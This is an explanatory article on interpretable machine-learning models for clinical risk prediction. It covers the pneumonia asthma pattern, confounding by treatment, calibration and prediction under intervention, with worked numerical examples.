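# Interpretable models for clinical risk prediction, and whether they help catch learned errors before deployment

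## Risk prediction in hospitals and what makes a model interpretable

Clinical risk prediction means estimating, from a patient's hospital records, the probability that the patient will die, deteriorate or be readmitted. Doctors have long done this with short scores that they can add up by hand. Since the 1990s researchers have also used machine learning, in which a program fits a model to the records of thousands of past patients. Some of these models are too complex for anyone to read. They can predict very well and still be unsafe to act on, because a model learns any patterns in the records, including those that come from how hospitals treated people. An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read. A common argument for building such models in medicine is that clinicians who can read a model will find its errors before anyone uses it on patients.

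### Admission and discharge

Most of the examples come from two hospital decisions, one of which is where to treat pneumonia. Community-acquired pneumonia, the kind people catch outside hospital, accounts for over 100,000 admissions a year in the UK, with an in-hospital death rate of about 10%, according to Hatton, Atkin and colleagues (2026), in *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*. After diagnosis, a doctor can send the patient home with antibiotics or admit them to a ward or intensive care. Treatment at home is much cheaper, most patients prefer it, and it keeps them away from infections that circulate in hospitals. *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* puts inpatient care at roughly 80–95% of the direct medical cost of the disease in the United States. The danger is that a patient sent home may then get much worse.

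Guidelines recommend that doctors combine their own judgement with a severity score. The British score, CURB-65, counts five findings: new confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. American guidelines recommend the Pneumonia Severity Index over CURB-65. It uses twenty items to sort patients into five classes, with home treatment for classes I and II and observation or a short stay for class III. Both scores measure severity by the risk of death within 30 days. Hatton and colleagues point out that this risk is only part of what the doctor needs to know, since the decision should depend on how much the patient would benefit from admission and how much harm the stay could do. Risk of death and benefit from admission usually go together, but when they don't, a model that predicts death accurately can be a poor guide to who should be admitted.

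The other decision comes at the end of a stay, when the hospital wants to know whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Since October 2012 Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, has cut payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains in *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that an unplanned readmission counts whatever the diagnosis, and whether the patient goes back to the same hospital or to another acute care hospital. CMS compares each hospital's rate with an expected rate for six conditions and procedures, including pneumonia, and applies any cut to all of the hospital's Medicare discharges that year. Staff might respond to a high predicted risk by delaying the discharge, explaining the medicines again or arranging a follow-up visit, but the prediction does not show which of these would help.

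### From past records to a probability

Training starts from a table of past patients, with a row for each patient, a column for each variable and a final column for the outcome. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the best-known paper on this subject, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died, with 46 variables for each patient. They trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing. A flexible model can memorise chance patterns in its training records, so it should be judged on patients it has not seen. To predict readmission, Caruana and colleagues trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013.

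Testing a model on held-out patients shows whether it has memorised its training data. It is much less effective at detecting patterns that come from how hospitals treated their patients. If doctors gave one group unusually good care, that group also did unusually well in the test records, so a model that has learned this pattern scores better.

The models discussed here add up contributions to risk on the scale of log odds. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9, or one to nine, and log odds of about −2.2. A risk of 50% means log odds of zero. The models add log odds because a sum of probabilities can exceed 100% (three contributions of 40% would make 120%), while any value of the log odds converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7,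 which raises a risk of 10% to 23%, or a risk of 50% to 73%.

Logistic regression is the simplest model of this type:

log odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a variable, each b is a weight, and b₀ is the starting point. In an invented example, b₀ is −3.0 and the weights are 0.8 for an age over 65, 1.0 for fast breathing, and 0.9 for cancer. A patient with none of these has a predicted risk of 4.7%. A 70-year-old who is breathing fast has a sum of −3.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = −1.2, which gives a risk of 23%. If she also has cancer, the sum is −0.3 and the risk is 43%. Training finds the weights that make the recorded deaths and survivals as probable as possible, without accounting for the treatment patients received. With a single weight for a variable such as temperature, each extra degree adds the same amount to the sum, so the variable's effect is a straight line. Generalized additive models,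 which became the standard interpretable choice for this work, replace the line with a curve and still add the variables' effects together.

### Ranking patients and getting the numbers right

Researchers usually report a model's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Suppose a model gave risks of 40% and 12% to two patients who died, and 20%, 8% and 3% to three who lived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived. The model ranks every pair correctly except the one in which the patient who died was given 12% and the patient who lived 20%, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

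Halving every prediction would keep patients in the same order of risk and leave the AUC at 0.83, but it would change the model's calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome.

The difference between ranking patients correctly and estimating their risk accurately matters when a threshold decides who gets treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that another team had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would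 select 206. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) accordingly recommends reporting both the AUC and a calibration plot. However, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine repeatedly find that calibration is the measure studies most often omit.

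### Patterns that are true and still unsafe

A model that does well on both measures can still hurt people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients with the longest expected survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model correctly predicts poor survival for those patients, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have gained from treatment die sooner without it. This widens the survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, so the AUC after deployment is as good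 as before or better.

For pneumonia the decision is reversed, since hospitals want to admit high-risk patients and send the rest home. In the nearest case that van Amsterdam and colleagues work out, where everyone received an effective treatment before the model was deployed, a harmful model does lose AUC after deployment. Someone monitoring the model could notice the drop, but only after patients had died. They also show that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both on the old records and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome, and is therefore useless for the treatment decision.

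An unsafe pattern is one the model learned that would harm patients if the prediction guided the intended decision, whether or not the pattern is true of the training data. The standard example is the pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records because asthmatic patients had received more intensive care.

Machine-learning researchers tend to call such patterns spurious, but the word fits the asthma pattern badly. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal and arises by chance or from a third factor. There is arguably a causal path from asthma to survival, because asthma led doctors to treat patients more aggressively and the treatment saved lives. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition.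 The others called a correlation spurious for more practical reasons, often several at once: it would not generalise to new data (126 papers), it was irrelevant to the task (104), it was harmful (80), or a human would not use it (53). Of these, only harm clearly applies to the asthma pattern. The pattern generalises to new patients as long as doctors keep treating asthmatics the same way, asthma is relevant to a lung infection, and a doctor would also use it, though as a sign of higher risk.

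A correlation can be spurious by the standard definition and still be good for prediction. For example, Bell and Wang mention that the tidal range predicts how bright the night will be, because both depend on the phase of the moon.

Whether a learned pattern is harmful depends on how the hospital uses the model. A hospital that wanted to forecast next winter's pneumonia deaths under its present routines would get a better forecast by leaving the asthma pattern in. The pattern becomes dangerous when the hospital uses the predictions to decide who gets the care that produced the pattern. So inspecting the model can't establish that a pattern is unsafe unless the inspector also knows how the hospital will use the predictions.

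### What people mean by "interpretable"

If accuracy on old records cannot reveal such patterns, it makes sense to look inside the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a similar reason for the demand for interpretability. He argues that people ask for it when scoring well on tests is not the same as working well in the real world. He also complains that hardly anyone defines the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. The term is used for at least three different things.

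The most demanding of these is that a person can read the whole model. Reading the invented weights above takes a few seconds. Caruana and colleagues call such models "intelligible", and other authors call them "glass-box". Lipton doubts, however, that linear models or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because nobody can hold one in mind if it has enough variables or branches, and a small neural network might be easier to follow. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues has 56 terms, all of which a person could read with some patience, but their readmission model has more than 4,000.

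A model is interpretable in a weaker sense if a person can trace a single prediction. The 70-year-old's 23% came from 0.8 for age and 1.0 for breathing, and predictions from any additive model can be traced this way, however large the model is. This is useful at the bedside but can miss errors. A bad weight on asthma affects only the predictions for asthmatic patients, and because it lowers their predicted risk, a list of the factors that raised a patient's risk most would leave it out.

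Post hoc explanations leave the model a black box and use a second method to explain its predictions after training. The usual methods are LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the black box for patients similar to a given one, and SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each variable. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes errors in how the model describes the data from errors in how the explanation describes the model. The second kind of error is small when people can read the model directly, but with a complex black box it can be large and is hard to notice.

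*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, and found that race mattered in the approximation. The journalists concluded that COMPAS itself used race beyond what age and criminal history would account for, but Rudin and colleagues argue that this does not follow. An explanation of a clinical model could mislead a doctor in the same way, or could miss an unsafe pattern in the model. Rudin and colleagues also note that being able to read a model gives people grounds for deciding whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to.

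### The claim in three steps

The claim that clinicians who can read a model will catch its errors before deployment needs three things to go right:

1. The error is visible in the model.
2. A clinician recognises it as an error.
3. The correction makes the model safer.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. If each step succeeded in four out of five of the cases that reached it, only about half of the errors would be repaired.

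An error may not be visible when several related variables share it, because none of their weights looks odd alone. A variable's weight also depends on which other variables the model includes. Lipton notes that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who knows that vaccines work would object only to the version in which vaccination appears to raise the risk.

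A reader can see a pattern in a model's graph and still not know how to interpret it. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues, who built the model, suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact of the fitting, but they do not settle on an explanation.

Even if everyone agrees that the weight on asthma is wrong, somebody still has to choose a better one. Caruana and colleagues say an expert could set it to zero or make it positive. That choice relies on judgement, because asthmatics in the records nearly always got intensive care, which leaves little evidence on how they fare without it. Removing the variable instead may not work if the records contain a proxy, another variable that carries much the same information, such as a prescription for an inhaler.

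The steps also need different kinds of evidence. A published graph with an alarming curve shows that one error was visible. Testing whether clinicians recognise errors requires giving models to clinicians who have not been told what the errors are, and counting how many they find. Whether a correction helps depends on how patients do under the changed decisions, which the old records cannot show.

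## The 1990s pneumonia study and the asthma rule

The asthma pattern comes from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, which ran at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s and included machine-learning researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to lower the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the tool the team hoped to build. Doctors would consult it when they were unsure about sending a patient home, and ideally it would need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. Convenience was therefore already a reason for the team to prefer simple models.

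The team trained its first models on the 14,199 patients that Caruana and colleagues used again in 2015. All were inpatients, and their records came from MedisGroups, a database covering 78 hospitals in 23 American states. A model trained on these records can learn how likely patients are to die when they get hospital care, but a doctor considering sending someone home needs to know how that patient would do without it. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model built from these data relies on the assumption that hospital patients with a very low death rate would do no worse at home.

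Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, state the same assumption and explain why nobody can test it directly. The ideal trial would assign patients at random to home or hospital, which would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. They suggest instead giving the tool to a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. If asthmatics survived because of their hospital care, the assumption is false for them.

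### How the rule learner worked

One method the project tried was rule learning, in which a program called RL searched the training records for rules of the form "if the patient has these findings, predict this outcome". Ambrosino and colleagues give one rule that predicts low risk for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, and another that predicts high risk for a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60. RL kept a rule if it was right often enough on the training patients and covered at least one patient whom the earlier rules had missed.

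A second program then searched these rules for the set with the lowest total penalty for errors. The researchers could set a higher penalty for one kind of error than for the other. Calling a patient low-risk who then dies is much worse than calling a survivor high-risk. When the first error carried 30 times the penalty of the second, the chosen rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died, which is the 1% death rate the project's clinicians were aiming for. Accuracy fell from 90% with equal penalties to 45%, because the rules now labelled many survivors high-risk, but this mattered much less to the clinicians.

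When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. When no rule applied, it classified the patient as high-risk. Because of this default, a rule about asthma could hurt someone. If an asthmatic patient matched no other rule, the asthma rule would change the model's suggestion from admitting her to sending her home.

Each rule is easy to read, but someone still had to notice the asthma rule among many others. The rule-based models in the 1997 comparison had 204 rules on average, and the largest had 427.

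### What the team found about accuracy

Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods in 1997, including the rules, logistic regression and a neural network with about 600 weights. They used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients died. When they selected about 30% of the test patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, whichever model they used. Across the range they examined, from 10% to 60% of patients selected, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

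No model differed significantly from logistic regression at any level. The researchers estimated that showing a difference would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the model and the level. The regression may have had a small unfair advantage, because the researchers had used all 14,199 patients, including the test patients, to screen its variables.

Caruana and colleagues say that the neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on this dataset, but neither their paper nor the 1997 paper gives the networks' AUC. The table they refer to has no row for a neural network, and the 1997 paper reports error rates instead of AUCs. Caruana worked on the 1997 study and may well have got the figure from there.

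The larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77, comes from a different set of patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues studied 2,287 patients from five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, this time including people treated at home, in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005). They trained 11 models on 1,601 patients and tested them on the other 686. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. More than half of the dire outcomes in the test set did not involve death.

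The best model was a multitask neural network, which learned to predict other things, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay, at the same time as the dire outcome. Nobody knows these at admission, so they could not be inputs, but learning to predict them can help a network to judge how ill a patient is. The final model averaged ten such networks with 15,104 weights each, far too many for anyone to read. These are the AUCs of three of the models, by the number of patients in the training set:

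| Training patients | Multitask neural network | Rules | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| 800 | 0.862 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.828 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.774 |

Caruana and colleagues quote the gap in the last row. Logistic regression got much worse when it had the most data, which is unexpected for a method that is working properly. The authors suggest that the way they selected its variables may be the cause. With 800 or 1,200 training patients, the gap was less than half as large. On the full data, the human-readable rules came within 0.012 of the network, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison of 0.86 with 0.77 therefore exaggerates how much performance the project would have lost by choosing a readable model.

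Caruana and his co-authors argued in their 2005 paper that even small gains in prediction could save a lot of money, so it was important to look for models with the highest possible performance. This conclusion fits awkwardly with the later story. At one threshold, the network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, where doctors had sent home 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. They estimated that cutting admissions by as much in emergency departments across the United States would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. They called this preliminary and asked for further study, but they did not mention that anyone had rejected a neural network as unsafe.

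This estimate relies on the old assumption about home treatment. Of the 394 patients, 132 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues assumed that they would have done equally well at home. If hospital care had saved one of them from a dire outcome, that patient would count as a success for the network's advice. They defend the assumption by citing a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. That result is reassuring about pneumonia patients on average, but less so about a small group whose risk the model gets wrong.

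### Why the team set the network aside

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues described why the neural networks were rejected. One goal of the project was a clinical trial in which a model would estimate patients' risk before hospitals decided whether to admit them, and the neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate. Then the rule learner produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The data showed this pattern because hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care. The team concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern.

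Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have dealt with asthma in the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients or removing the asthma variable. They say the team rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive care, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending pregnant women home.

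Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that the team could correct by hand, and they could check the other weights for similar problems. So they decided to go ahead only with models they could read.

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues described the black-box nature of neural networks as a weakness, because it is difficult to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to add medical knowledge missing from the data. They did not give asthma as an example, and the asthma rule does not appear in any of the three papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005.

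### How much of the story holds up

The asthma pattern is in the data. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the MedisGroups patients. After adjusting for the other recorded risk factors, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. They report that these effects did not depend on the type of model they used.

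A 20% reduction in the odds lowers the log odds by about 0.22. This wouldn't affect whether most patients are admitted, because their risk is well above or well below the level at which a doctor would admit them. But if a patient's other findings gave her a 1.2% risk of death, having asthma would lower her predicted risk to 0.96%, and a hospital that sends people home when their risk is below 1% would send her home.

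The claim that the neural network had learned the pattern is an inference. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it had "certainly" done so, while *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) says that it "probably" did. The inference is very likely right, since the 1997 network had asthma among its inputs and the pattern turns up in other kinds of model. The team could have checked by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in each test patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. None of the papers reports such a check. It would only have worked for patterns that someone already suspected, so it could not have ruled out unknown errors.

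The explanation for the pattern is less well supported than the pattern itself. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care, and none of the dataset's 46 variables records it, so the explanation presumably came from doctors on the project. It is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Caruana added in 2017 that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Doctors may also admit asthmatics with milder pneumonia than they would other patients. Since the database contains only inpatients, the asthmatics in it would then be less ill to begin with, in ways the recorded findings might not fully capture.

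If intensive care kept the asthmatics alive, sending them home would be dangerous. But if they did better because they came early, an asthmatic who comes early may be at lower risk both at home and in hospital. Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised, but they cite no study for this. Letting a model send asthmatics home because of their asthma would still be reckless. But this is the standard example of an unsafe pattern, and Caruana and colleagues inferred its danger from medical knowledge rather than measuring it.

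The asthma rule and the 0.09 gap in AUC in the 2015 account probably come from different datasets. The large gap appeared in the 2005 study, where the final rule set used 22 variables and the logistic regression used 102, and neither list includes asthma. That study also counted an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as a dire outcome, so intensive care could not have made asthmatics admitted for that reason look safe. The asthma pattern appears in the MedisGroups data, where all the models were about equally accurate, so choosing the readable model probably meant giving up little accuracy and was a much easier decision than the 2015 account suggests.

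The argument about unknown errors still holds. Caruana and colleagues reason that because the networks were more accurate than the rules, they might have learned harmful patterns that the rules had missed. The small size of the difference in accuracy is little reassurance, because a pattern that affects only a few pregnant women would barely change the AUC.

However, readable models did not reveal everything either. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer interpretable model to the MedisGroups data and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the same cause as for asthma, and say that the original project had not recognised either problem. The models the team read in the 1990s may not have contained these patterns, or people may have read them and seen nothing wrong. Either way, a team that included pneumonia specialists and had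 readable models found one of at least three suspicious patterns.

### The Pneumonia Severity Index

Doctors still use the Pneumonia Severity Index, a score derived from the same patients. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) presented it in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*. They derived the index from the 14,199 adult MedisGroups inpatients whom Fine's research team had selected and shared with the Pittsburgh project. They then validated it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. The index's points are based on a logistic regression, so it is closely related to the model that the project preferred.

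The index first assigns patients to class I if they are aged 50 or under and have none of the listed diseases and no critical findings. About 0.1% of class I patients die, and doctors treat patients in this class at home. Everyone else then gets points for age, diseases, examination findings and test results. The diseases that count, according to Evigrade's *PSI/PORT calculator*, are cancer, liver disease, heart failure, stroke and chronic kidney disease. Asthma and chronic lung disease are not on the list.

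So a patient gets the same score with or without asthma. This is equivalent to giving asthma a weight of zero, one of the two corrections that Caruana and colleagues describe for logistic regression. It is safer than counting asthma in the patient's favour, but zero is still too low if asthmatics did well in the records only because of intensive care. A 40-year-old asthmatic with no other problems would be placed in class I and sent home. CURB-65, the shorter British score, also leaves out asthma, because none of its five items is a chronic disease.

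Doctors can at least see what these scores leave out. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* gives low blood oxygen 10 points, the same as high blood glucose, but notes under the points table that many clinicians consider low oxygen an absolute reason to admit the patient, whatever the total. A doctor who worries about asthma can override the score in the same way.

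## How treatment and record-keeping make sick patients look safe

The usual explanation of the asthma pattern is that intensive care saved many asthmatics whose pneumonia would otherwise have killed them. The training data show who had asthma and who died, but not the care they received in between. A model fitted to these data therefore includes the effect of that care in its weight for asthma, which makes asthma appear protective.

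The same thing can happen with any condition that worries doctors if they respond to it effectively, and better treatment makes the condition look safer.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. At home, 20% of the asthmatics would die, but all of them go to intensive care, where 8% die. In this simplified example, 11% of the other patients die, and the same share would die at home. The records show 80 deaths among the 1,000 asthmatics and 990 among the 9,000 others.

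In log odds, 8% is −2.44 and 11% is −2.09, so a model whose only variable is asthma gives it a weight of −0.35, the difference between them. But a decision about sending patients home should compare 20% with 11%, which gives a weight of +0.70. If the hospital used the model to admit everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it would admit the patients who gain nothing from admission and send the asthmatics home, where 200 of them would die instead of 80. Collecting more records, even a million, would only make the estimate of −0.35 more precise.

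In this case the weight has the wrong sign, which a doctor reading the model could notice. That depends on how many asthmatics got intensive care. Suppose that doctors had sent a random share of them there and the rest home:

| Asthmatics sent to intensive care | Recorded death rate of asthmatics | Weight on asthma |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | −0.35 |
| 75% | 11% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 14% | +0.28 |
| 25% | 17% | +0.51 |
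| 0% | 20% | +0.70 |

If half of the asthmatics went to intensive care, the model gives asthma a positive weight, as a doctor would expect. But it still puts an asthmatic's risk at 14%, when her risk at home is 20%. Someone who checked only whether each variable raises or lowers the risk as expected would miss this error.

### One patient, two risks

In this example, an asthmatic patient's risk is 8% under the care that patients like her usually get, and 20% if the hospital does not admit her. A model trained on ordinary hospital records estimates the first figure. *From algorithms to action* explains that such a model predicts outcomes on the assumption that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. A doctor deciding whether to admit her can't assume this, and needs to know her risk if she is not admitted.

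*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) shows that other branches of medicine have the same problem. QRISK3 predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins, but ignored whether they began to take them later. The predictions therefore apply to a population in which some people go on to get statins. A doctor who reads a prediction as the risk without statins, and uses it to decide who needs them, may treat too few people. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call starting treatment later "treatment drop-in". They point out that anyone who uses a model to choose whom to treat is implicitly reading its predictions as the risk without treatment.

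A patient's risk of death under usual care can differ widely from their risk without a particular treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues analysed data on 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated a 43% risk of dying within ten years if transplants continued as before, and 59–62%, depending on the method, if nobody got a transplant. They also estimated a 34% risk of dying before getting a transplant, a third figure that could be called the patient's risk of death.

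Papers on prediction models often don't make clear which risk the model estimates. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models of the time to death on dialysis. Five of the studies did not report how they handled transplants. Another five stopped following patients at the transplant, which amounts to estimating the risk of death without a transplant, but none explained this.

The usual-care risk is still useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that prediction models without a causal basis are futile or harmful, since such models aim to predict what will happen, not what an intervention would change. That is a fair defence of a model used to tell patients what to expect, but not of one used to decide which patients to send home.

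### Prediction under intervention

The alternative is prediction under intervention, which *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes as estimating a patient's outcome under a specific treatment strategy. For pneumonia, such a model could estimate each patient's risk at home with antibiotics and their risk in hospital. Doctors could then admit the patients whose risk hospital care would reduce most. In the worked example, asthmatics would have a risk of 20% at home and 8% in hospital, while everyone else would have a risk of 11% in either place.

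The best data for this come from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. With ordinary records, van Geloven and colleagues say, the estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Positivity.** The data must include both treated and untreated patients of every kind. If every asthmatic went to intensive care and nobody else did, a column for intensive care would be identical to the column for asthma, and no method could separate their effects.
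- **Exchangeability.** The records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors sent the sicker half of the asthmatics to intensive care, those at home would be the milder cases, and their death rate would understate the danger to the rest.
- **Consistency.** Untreated patients in the records must have fared as they would in a world without the treatment. This could fail if people behaved more carefully once they knew that no treatment was available, but van Geloven and colleagues consider it less of an obstacle.

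When the records show how sick each patient was, researchers can correct for doctors' choices by weighting the patients. Suppose doctors sent home 20% of the severe asthma cases and 80% of the mild ones. To estimate the risk at home, researchers count each severe case sent home five times (1/0.2) and each mild one 1.25 times (1/0.8). The weighted group then has the same mix of severe and mild cases as all the asthmatics. But if doctors judged severity by something nobody wrote down, such as how frightened the patient looked, the weights will be wrong and researchers won't be able to tell from the data.

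The MedisGroups records cover only inpatients, so they can't meet the first condition for the admission decision. Weighting the records can't provide evidence about patients at home.

Researchers can sometimes take the missing treatment effect from outside sources such as clinical trials. Sperrin and colleagues discuss a method by Xu and colleagues that uses such effects to adjust prediction models. If a trial showed that intensive care cuts an asthmatic's odds of death by 65%, the hospital in the worked example could add 1.06 to her log odds, which would raise her predicted risk from 8% back to 20%. That figure would be hard to get for real asthmatics with pneumonia, because the trial would have to withhold intensive care from some of them.

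Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that the main problem was the plan to use a model of hospital patients to decide about treatment at home, not the weight on asthma. They criticise Caruana and colleagues for proposing to change the weight instead of pointing out that the model was wrong for the decision.

The criticism is partly right, because correcting the weight on asthma still leaves the weights on age, blood pressure and everything else reflecting patients who got hospital care. But Lasko and colleagues also credit the readable model with revealing the problem.

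### How an accurate model does harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when using a model that predicts risk under usual care harms patients. They consider a simple setting with one yes-or-no variable and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. If the hospital stops treating a group because of the model, it harms that group exactly when the treatment was helping them, regardless of how accurate the model was on the old records.

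A hospital that monitors a model's AUC after deployment can easily misinterpret a fall. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a fall is a sign of harm: in the worked example, the AUC would drop from 0.51 to 0.46 as asthmatics began to die at home. But if the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the patients whom the model calls high-risk, the same fall means that the treatment is saving them, and withdrawing the model would lead to more deaths. Most real cases involve continuous variables or past treatment that varied between patients, which Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work.

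Retraining the model on newer records may not fix the error either. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, but the hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. Such patients then die without ECMO, and the model retrained on their records predicts a 0% chance of survival.

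Retraining could make the model alternate between rating asthma as raising the risk and as lowering it. Once asthmatics were dying at home, a model trained only on the latest records would link asthma to higher risk, and the hospital would admit them again. Their death rate would fall to 8%, the next model would link asthma to lower risk, and the hospital would send them home.

### Traces of treatment in risk curves

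A lower predicted risk for patients with asthma is easy to notice because people expect asthma to raise the risk. Lengerich and colleagues looked for less obvious signs of treatment in risk curves, which show how much each variable adds to the predicted log odds. They found lower odds of death with asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, as well as some strange curves for measurements in the MedisGroups data.

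One of these risk curves is for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The risk of death falls once creatinine exceeds 5 mg/dL, even though this level indicates advanced kidney trouble. Another curve is for systolic blood pressure, where the risk jumps as the pressure drops below 80. Treatment may well change at these round numbers, because guidelines and severity scores often use them as thresholds, whereas illness probably doesn't suddenly get worse there.

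Eight simulated cases show how treatment could produce such shapes. Each combines one of four treatment effects with a treatment threshold that doctors follow either strictly or loosely. The treatment flattens the risk, limits it, lowers the measured substance or gives everyone the same benefit. When doctors strictly follow a threshold that is too high, the risk climbs up to the threshold and then drops sharply, because patients just below it miss a treatment that would have helped them. When doctors follow the threshold loosely, the drop is gradual and the curve has a hump.

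Lengerich and colleagues then wrote two tests to find jumps and humps automatically. The test for jumps takes a step in the curve and replaces it with a straight slope between the neighbouring points. It compares how probable the recorded outcomes are under each version:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with the slope)

A large positive T means that a jump fits the patient data better than a gradual change. To test for reversals, the researchers look for the point where the curve switches between rising and falling. They search only for humps, where risk peaks at a middle value, because valleys are normal for many measurements, where too little and too much are both dangerous. They also refit the model on 100 random resamples of the patients to estimate the uncertainty in each part of the curve.

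Neither test would find the asthma pattern. A patient either has asthma or doesn't, so the graph has only two points and cannot have a hump. Finding the error takes someone who knows which way the effect should go. The tests would also miss an effect that treatment had weakened without reversing, such as the weight of +0.28 in the worked example.

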